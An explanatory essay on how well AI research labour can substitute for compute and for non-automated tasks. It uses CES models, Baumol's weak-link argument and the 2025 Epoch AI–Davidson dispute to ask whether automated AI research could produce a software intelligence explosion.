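# Complementarity between automatable and non-automatable inputs to AI progress

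## What the elasticity of substitution is and why it matters for AI progress

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on researchers who think up new methods and write code, computer chips to test those methods and train models, electricity to run the chips, and data for the models to learn from. AI systems can now do a growing share of the researchers' work, but chips and electricity still have to come from factories and power stations. If AI systems multiplied the supply of research work a hundredfold while the number of chips stayed the same, AI might progress many times faster or hardly faster at all, depending on how well research work can substitute for chips.

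The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is high, plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of another, but when it is low, the scarce input limits progress. The value of σ matters because some researchers expect AI systems that improve AI software to set off faster and faster progress without any new hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from an economic model that this acceleration is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below 1.

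### The inputs

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) trace AI progress to two sources. Developers can use more computing power, usually with more data. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was basically a larger GPT-2, yet it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Developers can also improve the software, which here means everything except the hardware: a model's architecture, its training method, the selection of data, and the programs around the model that let it use tools or work through a long task.

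Better software comes from research, which has its own inputs. Research labour is the thinking, coding and decision-making done by people or AI systems. Experiment compute is the computing capacity used to test ideas, for example by training a model with a new architecture to see whether it learns faster. Training compute is used to train the models that a company plans to release. Inference compute is used to run models after training, including those that do research.

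A company can move many of the same chips between training, experiments and inference. Final training runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and most of the rest went to experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. Still, a shortage of compute for one use can matter when a shortage for another does not. Tadepalli (2026) models only inference compute in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and cautions that the results leave open whether a lack of compute for experiments or training would stop an acceleration.

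AI systems can already supply part of the research labour and, by writing training examples, part of the data. They cannot directly supply any of the three kinds of compute. AI research labour itself needs inference compute, but Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute used to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Better software then lets the same chips run more copies, so research labour could grow very fast while the stock of chips hardly changes.

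### Measuring substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio in which a cost-minimising firm uses two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. For example, a firm that digs trenches can use excavators or labourers with spades. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of renting an excavator, and the firm responds by using 2 per cent more excavators per labourer, σ is 2. If it uses only half a per cent more, σ is 0.5.

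How a firm responds to prices depends partly on its technology. Labourers with spades can dig a trench without an excavator, so the firm can switch between the two. But an excavator needs a driver. A hundred drivers with one machine dig little more than a few drivers working in shifts, and however expensive drivers become, the firm cannot replace them with more machines that nobody drives. σ is therefore close to zero for excavators and their drivers.

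Two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If wages rise and σ is below 1, a firm cuts back on labour by too little to offset the higher wage, so labour's share of its spending rises. If σ is above 1, labour's share falls, and if σ is exactly 1, it stays the same.

Whitfill and Wu give intuitions for and against the idea that more AI research labour can make up for limited experimental compute. More labour could replace some experiments, because researchers with more time can design tests more carefully, choose better among ideas and try things out at a small scale first. But someone eventually has to check whether an idea works, and that check may take a lot of compute however much thought went into the idea.

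To turn either intuition into numbers, economists use a formula in which σ is the same at every ratio of the inputs, the constant elasticity of substitution or CES production function:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour and F is the research effort they produce together. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The parameter ρ (rho) is another way of expressing σ, and papers use either. It is negative for complements and positive for substitutes.

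It takes one step to see why σ is constant. A firm that minimises its costs buys inputs until the ratio of what one more unit of each would add to output equals the ratio of their prices. With wage w and compute price r_K, the formula then gives

K/L = [γ/(1 − γ)]^σ × (w/r_K)^σ

so that a 1 per cent rise in w/r_K raises K/L by σ per cent, whatever the starting point. This equation is also what allows researchers to estimate σ from companies' wages, headcounts and chip prices.

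The CES formula has some familiar special cases. As σ approaches zero, F approaches the smaller of K and L, as with one driver per excavator. As σ grows without limit, F becomes a weighted sum, and a unit of one input always replaces the same amount of the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

### One input fixed, the other growing

Set K and L both to 1 today. F is then 1 as well, and every later value reads as a multiple of today's research effort. Now keep compute at 1 and let labour grow:

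F = [γ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and F approaches γ^(1/ρ). Additional labour cannot raise research effort above that ceiling. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so L^ρ and F both grow without limit. If σ = 1, F equals L^(1−γ), which also grows without limit, although each doubling of labour less than doubles research effort.

If σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L). A hundredfold rise in labour raises F to 1/0.505, or about 1.98. As labour grows without limit, F only approaches 1/0.5, or 2. The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ, keeping γ at 0.5.

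| σ | ρ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

In the column for a tenfold rise in labour, the result increases only from 2.4 at σ = 0.71 to 3.2 at σ = 1, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. With ten thousand times the labour, the same two values of σ give 5.3 and 100. A company could therefore multiply its research labour several times over without learning which value of σ is correct.

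Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same formula with equal weights and interprets the ceiling as the maximum speed of software progress with today's compute. It treats the weight, γ, as less important than ρ. ρ determines whether a ceiling exists, but the ceiling's height is also very sensitive to γ. At the starting point, γ equals the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1 per cent. For a firm that minimises its costs, it also equals compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that this share is about two-thirds for leading AI companies. Raising γ from one-half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 at σ = 0.71, and from 32 to 7.6 at σ = 0.83.

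The ceiling also depends on the stock of experiment compute. If that stock doubles, the highest attainable research effort doubles too, because the CES function's output doubles when all its inputs double. With a low σ, AI progress can therefore still continue once labour is abundant, but research effort can grow no faster than the supply of compute.

### From research effort to progress

Research effort is not yet progress. To connect them, economists use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Others have since applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recount. For AI software it reads

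Ȧ = θA^φF^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Ȧ is the speed at which A rises, and θ (theta) is a constant that fixes the units.

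The exponent φ (phi) describes whether ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, θA^(φ−1)F^λ. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises unless research effort keeps increasing. With φ = 0, for example, the same effort produces half the growth rate after A has doubled. If φ were above 1, each advance would make the next proportional gain easier, and progress would speed up even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

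The parameter λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams working at the same time may find the same trick, or one may have to wait for the other's results. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the speed of progress. Then the hundredfold rise in labour that gave 3.9 times the research effort at σ = 0.71 would make AI software improve only about twice as fast. A constant λ may still overstate progress when effort jumps suddenly. Ho and Whitfill object that in this equation infinite effort produces infinite progress at once, whereas even an unlimited number of the best researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

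The two exponents combine into one number, the returns to research:

r = λ/(1 − φ)

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency, A, doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as effort, so researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives r = 1.

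Once AI systems do the research, an r of 1 separates progress that slows down from progress that speeds up. Eth and Davidson imagine a fixed set of chips that runs a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third eighteen, because the easy discoveries are gone. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress slows down although the workforce keeps doubling, and r is about 0.63. Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before: two, then three, then four and a half. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and in theory the infinite series finishes after eight months. Here r is about 1.7. If each doubling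 took exactly twice as many papers as the last, r would be 1 and every doubling would take two months.

No real process reaches infinity, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches physical limits. But the example illustrates self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate of AI progress rises even though compute and human labour stay fixed. Much of the literature calls this a software intelligence explosion, though definitions differ on how long the acceleration must last. Cunningham and colleagues apply the term to conditions at a given moment, so a temporary acceleration counts. Tadepalli requires the growth rate to keep rising however far the technology has advanced.

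A one-off speed-up meets neither definition. If σ is 0.71, λ is 1, and automation multiplies research labour by a hundred within a few months, software progress would run at 3.9 times its previous speed. It could never exceed 5.7 times that previous speed without more chips. This would be a dramatic change, but growth would then slow again because research effort would be close to its ceiling and ideas would be getting harder to find.

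The imaginary company with its papers avoids this only because it never runs experiments. It uses all its chips to run researchers, so research effort doubles whenever the workforce does. If research also needs a fixed stock of experiment compute and σ is below 1, each doubling of the workforce adds less than the last, and an r above 1 no longer guarantees acceleration.

### Extending a past trend

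There are at least estimates of r. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared growth in the efficiency of computer vision with growth in the number of researchers and got a median of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for four other fields, including computer chess and solvers for logical problems, run from 0.8 to 3.5. Eth and Davidson, who collect these figures, say the main problem with them is that computing power was also growing during the years studied, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more and larger experiments. To allow for this, they lower their best guess for AI software from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, which puts the critical value of 1 well inside the range.

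Better statistics will not easily separate the effects of labour and compute from a single rising curve. Erdil and colleagues note that a count of researchers can miss growth in experiment compute, among other things. They also find that, in practice, every measure of research inputs may fail to explain the record significantly better than the assumption that inputs make no difference.

Compute and staff rose together. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI after late 2022, converted to yearly rates, show compute growing about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar rates for the industry, with staff at the leading companies doubling or tripling every year and the number of chips growing 3.3-fold.

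When both inputs grow at the same rate, the growth of research effort does not depend on σ, so it cannot be used to estimate σ. Ten times the compute with ten times the labour gives ten times the effort whether σ is 0.5, 2 or anything in between. σ matters only when the ratio of the inputs changes, and then its effect quickly becomes large. A hundredfold rise in labour alone gives 2 times the effort at σ = 0.5 and 30 times at σ = 2. OpenAI's ratio did change somewhat, but towards more compute per employee, whereas abundant AI researchers would mean far more research labour per chip. Estimates from other industries do not cover such a large change either. According to Forethought, they often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold.

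A forecaster who extrapolates from the past rate of AI progress assumes that compute and research labour will keep growing roughly in step. If labour grows much faster than compute, the forecaster also needs a value for the elasticity of substitution (σ), which cannot be estimated from the trend alone.

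## Tasks that machines cannot yet do: Baumol's argument and the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones

AI systems may be unable to do some parts of research for years, so a company with unlimited chips could still run short of people. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. If AI systems do nine-tenths of the work and become enormously fast at it, progress will depend on the remaining tenth. The economist William Baumol made a general version of this argument in 1967.

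### Baumol's two sectors

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol divided the economy into activities like manufacturing, where output per worker keeps rising, and activities like live music, where it can hardly rise. A half-hour quintet takes two and a half hours of labour from its five musicians, whatever happens to technology. Musicians' wages have to keep up with factory wages, or musicians would leave for other work. Concerts therefore keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

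In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers either make goods or care for the sick, and people want equal amounts of both. At first each worker can produce one unit of either a year, so 50 workers do each job. Then productivity in goods keeps doubling while productivity in care stays the same.

| Doublings of productivity in goods | Workers making goods | Workers giving care | Units of each produced | Growth from the latest doubling | Price of care, in goods |
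|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33% | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20% | 4 |
| 3 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 11% | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 94 | 94 | 6% | 16 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1% | 1,024 |

Everyone earns the same wage and prices cover only wages, so care's share of the workforce is also its share of spending. This share rises from 50 to 94 per cent after four doublings. Consumption can never exceed 100 units of each, because providing 100 units of care would take all 100 workers. Baumol likewise concluded that growth falls towards zero if the workforce is fixed and people want the two outputs in constant proportions.

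This happens only if σ is below 1, but people do not have to want strict proportions. At σ = 0.5, care's share of spending after four doublings is 80 per cent instead of 94. At σ = 2, people would buy so many more of the cheaper goods that care's share would fall to 6 per cent, and the economy would keep growing along with productivity in goods.

The American economy has behaved much as Baumol predicted. In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), William Nordhaus studied industry data from 1948 to 2001 and found that relative prices rose in industries with slow productivity growth. Those industries also made up a growing share of the economy, which slowed overall productivity growth.

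### Many tasks instead of two sectors

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones replaced Baumol's sectors with a long list of tasks. Automation in their model means that machines take over a task people used to do. They applied the model to both the production of goods and research. Tadepalli has since adapted it to AI research, where the machines are AI systems running on chips.

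Number the tasks from 0 to 1, and let y(i) be the amount of task i that someone or something carries out. Total output is then

R = (∫₀¹ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

The integral adds up the contributions of all tasks. Here σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another, for example more coding for less planning. In the previous section it measured how well research labour makes up for a lack of experiment compute, and the two values may differ.

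The exponent is again negative when σ is below 1. A task done in unlimited quantity therefore adds nothing to the sum, and a task left undone makes the sum infinite and output zero, so every task is essential. But within an automated task, a machine can replace a person completely. AI systems could make every human programmer at a company redundant and still speed up its research only moderately, because programming is only one of the many tasks involved.

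Suppose AI systems can do 90 per cent of the tasks, σ is 0.5, and all the human researchers move to the remaining 10 per cent. If the AI systems supply 10 times as much labour as the original staff, research output is 11 times what it was before automation. If they supply 100 times as much as the original staff, output is 55 times its old level, rising to 93 times with 1,000 times as much and 99 times with 10,000. After that, output can grow much further only if the company hires more people, the people get better at their tasks, or AI systems take over some of those tasks.

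In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti describe the same outcome for a whole economy. If machines can never do 5 per cent of the tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti guess that this rate is 0.5 per cent a year.

At full automation no task depends on people, so this limit disappears. In the wider economy, machines can then produce more machines without human labour, and Aghion, Jones and Jones show that growth can become explosive if machines do all the work in both production and research. In AI research with a fixed stock of chips, progress would then accelerate if the returns to research, r, were above 1 and the need to run experiments did not slow it.

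### The ceiling when people move to the remaining tasks

The limit of 100 in the example follows from a short calculation. At the start, L researchers spread evenly over all the tasks, so y(i) = L everywhere and R = L. Now let AI systems do a share α of the tasks in unlimited quantity. Those tasks drop out of the sum. The L researchers divide themselves over the remaining share, 1 − α, so each of those tasks gets L/(1 − α):

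R = [(1 − α) × (L/(1 − α))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R = (1 − α)^(−σ/(1−σ)) × L/(1 − α)

R = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli proves that no other division of labour does better.

As the middle line shows, moving people to the remaining tasks multiplies the labour on each by 1/(1 − α), which is 10 when α is 90 per cent. At σ = 0 this is the only gain, so output can rise to at most 10 times its starting level. Computer scientists call this result Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel processors in 1967. If only 90 per cent of a program's running time can be divided among processors, the program can run at most ten times faster, however many processors are used.

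At σ = 0.5, the rest of the formula adds another factor of 10, so the ceiling is 100. The abundant output of the automated tasks can replace some of the scarce human work. For example, researchers with unlimited free coding could build a dozen versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to build.

| σ between tasks | Ceiling with 50% automated | With 90% | With 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
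| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 2,200 | 4.6 million |

The largest numbers matter little in practice. With 99 per cent of tasks automated and σ = 0.5, a company would need AI systems equivalent to nearly 10,000 times its original research labour to get even halfway to the ceiling, and a shortage of chips would probably stop it before then.

The ceilings also assume that people can change jobs. If the programmers whom AI replaces are not good at choosing research directions, the first factor of 10 disappears. The ceiling with 90 per cent automated is then 10 at σ = 0.5, and there is no gain at σ = 0. α also has to be the share of the original working time, which may differ a lot from the share of items on a list of tasks.

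### Weak links in the American economy

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". He points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of these tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at around 2 per cent a year.

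Jones and Tonetti ask how much richer the economy would be if one part of it became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If that part accounts for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so infinite software at σ = 0.5 would raise GDP by about 2 per cent. Cognitive work that AI could do accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. An unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by about 19 per cent at σ = 0.3 and more than triple it at σ = 0.75.

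The gain is only 19 per cent partly because the calculation leaves the replaced office workers idle. If the freed resources could do the remaining work equally well, 1.5 times as much of that work would get done, and GDP would rise by nearly 80 per cent. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the gain would start closer to 19 per cent.

Jones and Tonetti needed a record of past automation for their forecasts. They took output, wages and capital income from official statistics, mainly for American private business from 1950 to 2023, with separate data for agriculture and four other industries. Nobody had recorded which tasks machines were doing, so they used ChatGPT to list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far each task was automated in different years. By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81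 per cent in 2023.

They infer from these data that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. But if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 while machines improved at their actual pace, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth would have been lost. Capital's share of income would have fallen nearly to zero, instead of reaching 42 per cent, because the machines' output would have become so cheap. This is the Baumol effect, with machines as the fast-improving sector.

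The reliance on ChatGPT is a serious weakness. If tasks moved to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the estimated minimum lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the measure the "weak link" in their results.

The March 2026 version contains two main projections. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In theory, income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always require people. Under the historical pattern, the projection for the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines can eventually do every task or only 97 per cent of them.

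Of Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, σ = 0.3 does the most to keep growth slow. They offer two reasons for choosing such a low value. The first is existing estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. A literature survey by Gechert and colleagues finds a mean of 0.3, Young estimates 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. The second reason is the share of income that goes to computers in private business, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 per cent, although computing power kept growing enormously. Such a fall would be expected if σ is below 1, but the share also depends on how many new tasks computers take over, so one cannot tell from the decline how far below 1 σ is.

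A rough formula from the paper shows how much depends on this number. Growth eventually explodes if

Φ = (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

is above 1. Here 0.5 per cent is the yearly improvement in human productivity, 3 per cent is initial economic growth, and x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ = 0.3, the historical value of x, 1.7 per cent, puts Φ at almost exactly 1, while the computer industry's 4 per cent puts it at 2. If σ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, the historical pattern would give 1.3, enough for an eventual explosion. It would still take a long time. Even with Φ at 2, weak links delay the explosion by about 40 years.

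### How fast the list of human tasks can shrink

Economists expect much less growth than AI researchers do, largely because they pay attention to weak links, according to Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. The optimists' main reply is that the list of tasks left to people is not fixed.

Jones and Tonetti agree with that much. The full list of tasks in their model never changes, but machines keep taking over more of it. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, and a tractor is a new way to do it. The disagreement is over how fast machines take over. At a rate of 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks a year, the share left to people halves about every 40 years.

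In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor rejects this extrapolation, arguing that AI changed about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the change. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects that machines will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that are needed for growth, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

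This forecast depends on robots as versatile as human workers, and there is much less evidence for them than there is on cognitive tasks. Bayesian Investor also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. That seems wrong, because Bayesian Investor expects in the same post that energy will limit growth after 2030, and how much it does will depend on how well other inputs can substitute for energy.

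The reply is stronger for AI research than for the economy as a whole. Most of the work is done on computers, so AI systems can take it over without robots, and the average rate of automation across farms, shops and factories is a poor guide to how fast research will be automated. If the human share of research fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would rise from 100 to 10,000 times the starting output. For this reason, Tadepalli makes the automated share rise with the level of AI technology, though it may not rise fast enough to sustain an acceleration.

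### Nordhaus's test

Nordhaus looked for signs that the economy was escaping the Baumol effect in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2021. He defined a singularity as a point after which advances in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply. In his model, that acceleration depends on whether information technology can substitute for other inputs. If it can, computers should take a growing share of spending as they get cheaper, capital's share of national income should rise towards 100 per cent, and productivity growth should speed up.

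He compared these predictions with American data. Capital's share of income had risen as predicted, but productivity growth had not accelerated, so he concluded that the singularity was not near. Jones and Tonetti report a later decline in computers' share of income, which supports the same conclusion.

Nordhaus's data predate AI systems that could do much research, and they cover the whole economy, where AI companies' research departments are a tiny part. A company could automate nearly all of its research without visibly changing capital's share of national income or productivity growth, at least until its products spread. His result is good evidence that, despite cheap computing, slow-improving tasks still limited economic growth in the mid-2010s. Testing whether such tasks still limit AI research would require data from inside the companies.

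## Unlimited AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips: the 2025 dispute between Epoch AI and Tom Davidson

Even if AI systems could do every task in AI research, they would still have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that this constraint would soon stop an acceleration driven by software alone. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought replied in April that the limit is probably much further off. Neither side had a measurement of σ for AI research, so they argued mostly about whether estimates from other industries apply.

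### Epoch AI's argument

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett mainly argue that AI will create most of its value by automating ordinary work. AI research could be an exception, because AI systems that improve their own software can supply more research labour. If researchers' effort is the only input, Epoch AI's earlier estimates of the returns to research, r, imply that a self-sustaining acceleration is about as likely as not.

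Erdil and Barnett think that experiments are a second input, and that thinking can only partly replace them. Of the software fields they consider, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as evidence that experiments matter, but admit that it cannot show how strongly the two inputs complement each other.

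Erdil and Barnett take their estimate of σ from manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval put it at 0.7 between labour and capital, which makes ρ about −0.4. They claim that with this value a software-only acceleration would end before software had become ten times as efficient. They also point out that programmers have automated much of their own work, first with code libraries and lately with language models, yet science has not sped up dramatically. This is evidence about how research tasks complement one another, and only indirectly about experiments. Erdil and Barnett consider all this evidence low-quality and do not rule out a σ of 1 or more, but they conclude that a software-only acceleration is unlikely by default.

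They do not explain how they got from 0.7 to less than a factor of ten, and Davidson was not sure either. The equations for research effort and progress give a similar result. Suppose AI systems start with as much research labour as a company's staff supplies today, and that their labour then grows in step with software efficiency. Progress accelerates only while

r × L^ρ/(1 + L^ρ) > 1

If labour and compute have equal weights, the fraction is the percentage by which research effort rises when labour, L, rises by 1 per cent. It starts at one-half and shrinks as labour becomes abundant. If r is 3.5, the highest of Epoch AI's central estimates for different fields, the left side starts at 1.75. At ρ = −0.4, it falls to 1 and the acceleration ends once labour, and therefore efficiency, has grown 9.9-fold. If r is 3, the acceleration ends after a 5.7-fold gain, and if r is 2 or less, it never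 starts. At ρ = −0.2 and r = 3.5, the acceleration would continue until software was 98 times as efficient. Software would keep improving after the acceleration ended, but at a declining rate.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson reconstructs the argument as a limit on speed. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, the limit is about six times today's pace. He had been told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, and he calculates that this range puts the maximum speed between 2 and 100 times today's. At ρ = −0.1 it would be 1,024 times, so a small error in ρ greatly changes the maximum when ρ is near zero.

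Davidson begins with reasons to distrust the economic estimates of σ. They cover only a narrow range of input ratios and are hard to get right. Most also measure short-run effects, and long-run estimates tend to be higher. He cites Charles Jones's 2003 hypothesis that σ rises to 1 in the long run. A factory that suddenly has twice as many workers and no new equipment cannot use them well at first, but it can gradually reorganise production around them. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

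This helps only if some ways of doing research need little compute. Davidson gives what he calls a toy example, in which there are so many AI systems that they could do an experiment's arithmetic by reasoning through it, and labour replaces compute completely. This would not work with a fixed stock of chips, because AI systems need chips to reason, and doing the arithmetic that way would take far more compute than running the experiment.

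Davidson then argues that ρ should be higher in AI research than elsewhere, because economists' data cover what happens when firms add workers, while automated researchers could also become cleverer and faster. He cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Dan Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers compared a company where everyone is as good as the median employee with one where everyone is as good as the best. Their median guess was that the second would make progress six times as fast. A sixfold speedup is about the most that even unlimited labour could produce at ρ = −0.4. However, a real company already employs some of its best people, so it would gain less than sixfold, and eight guesses are weak evidence.

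Davidson also argues that researchers need compute only to run experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of experiments can grow even if the stock of chips is fixed. One objection is that only frontier-scale experiments matter, meaning those that use about as much compute as the largest training runs. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer frontier-scale experiments as the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute.

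This history is weak evidence because a leading company can run many large experiments even if the worldwide number falls. In 2024, OpenAI had enough research compute, not counting its final training runs, for hundreds of experiments that each used a hundredth as much compute as those runs.

Davidson relies most heavily on his own judgement of the maximum speed of progress, informed by conversations with AI researchers. He considers a limit below 10 times today's speed implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. A company with abundant labour could run smaller and better-designed experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every part of its software and generate much better ideas to test. A washing-machine factory has far less to gain from optimising every step and has no equivalent of a small-scale experiment, so Davidson expects manufacturing data to overstate the bottleneck.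 From this judgement of the maximum speed, he concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives no measurements of how much compute the savings would free, and he concedes that a sceptic could simply accept a low maximum.

His last reason is that developers need only one successful route to better AI. They might make a lot of progress by improving the programs around a model or by having AI systems write training data, neither of which necessarily requires many large experiments. Research as a whole would then have the ρ of whichever route relies least on compute. Davidson may be right for a while, but a company that concentrates on one route will exhaust that route's easy discoveries sooner.

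Davidson says that if ρ is between −0.2 and 0, compute makes little difference in the early stages, when total research labour is 10 to 1,000 times what people contribute. But at 1,000 times, the formula gives research effort of 10 times today's level at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0, a roughly threefold difference.

Davidson puts the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines it as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in less than a year without new hardware, where effective compute counts better software as if it were additional chips. If efficiency normally triples every year, that gain would take about ten and a half years. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, progress can be at most 5.7 times as fast as normal, so the gain would still take almost two years and his scenario could not happen.

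The two sides disagreed less in their conclusions than in their arguments. Epoch AI called a software-only acceleration unlikely, and even Davidson's upper estimate of its probability was below one-half. Davidson was unsure whether they disagreed about the conclusion at all. The disagreement was clearer later in 2025, when Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* predicted that the acceleration would likely last for at least several orders of magnitude of software progress, whereas Erdil and Barnett doubted that it could last for more than one order of magnitude.

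### One slow researcher and all the chips

The calculation that gives a sixfold maximum sets today's labour and compute to 1 and weights them equally. A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's note objected that this assumes today's companies have a balanced mix of the two. The commenter imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. Bob could set his own labour and compute to 1, choose ρ = −0.4, and conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make research only a few times faster. He would be wrong, because real AI companies already outpace him by much more than that.

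In the reverse example, a company has all its present staff, but its only compute is a person with an abacus. By the same reasoning, modern chips would make its progress only a few times faster.

Davidson replied that equal weights are a reasonable approximation in our world, though they would be a mistake in Bob's. Bob cannot use the chips he has, so he would pay almost nothing for more. Today's companies pay top researchers very high salaries, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input can be close to worthless.

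The CES formula supports this answer. If a company has a thousand median researchers who think at normal speed, Bob supplies one ten-thousandth as much labour. If the company's inputs are balanced and ρ is −0.4, Bob's research effort is about 1/1,900 of the company's. One per cent more chips would raise it by only 0.02 per cent, while unlimited labour would raise it about 10,600-fold. A low ρ is therefore compatible with Bob's slowness. The weights still have to be right for today's companies, because the ceiling is very sensitive to them.

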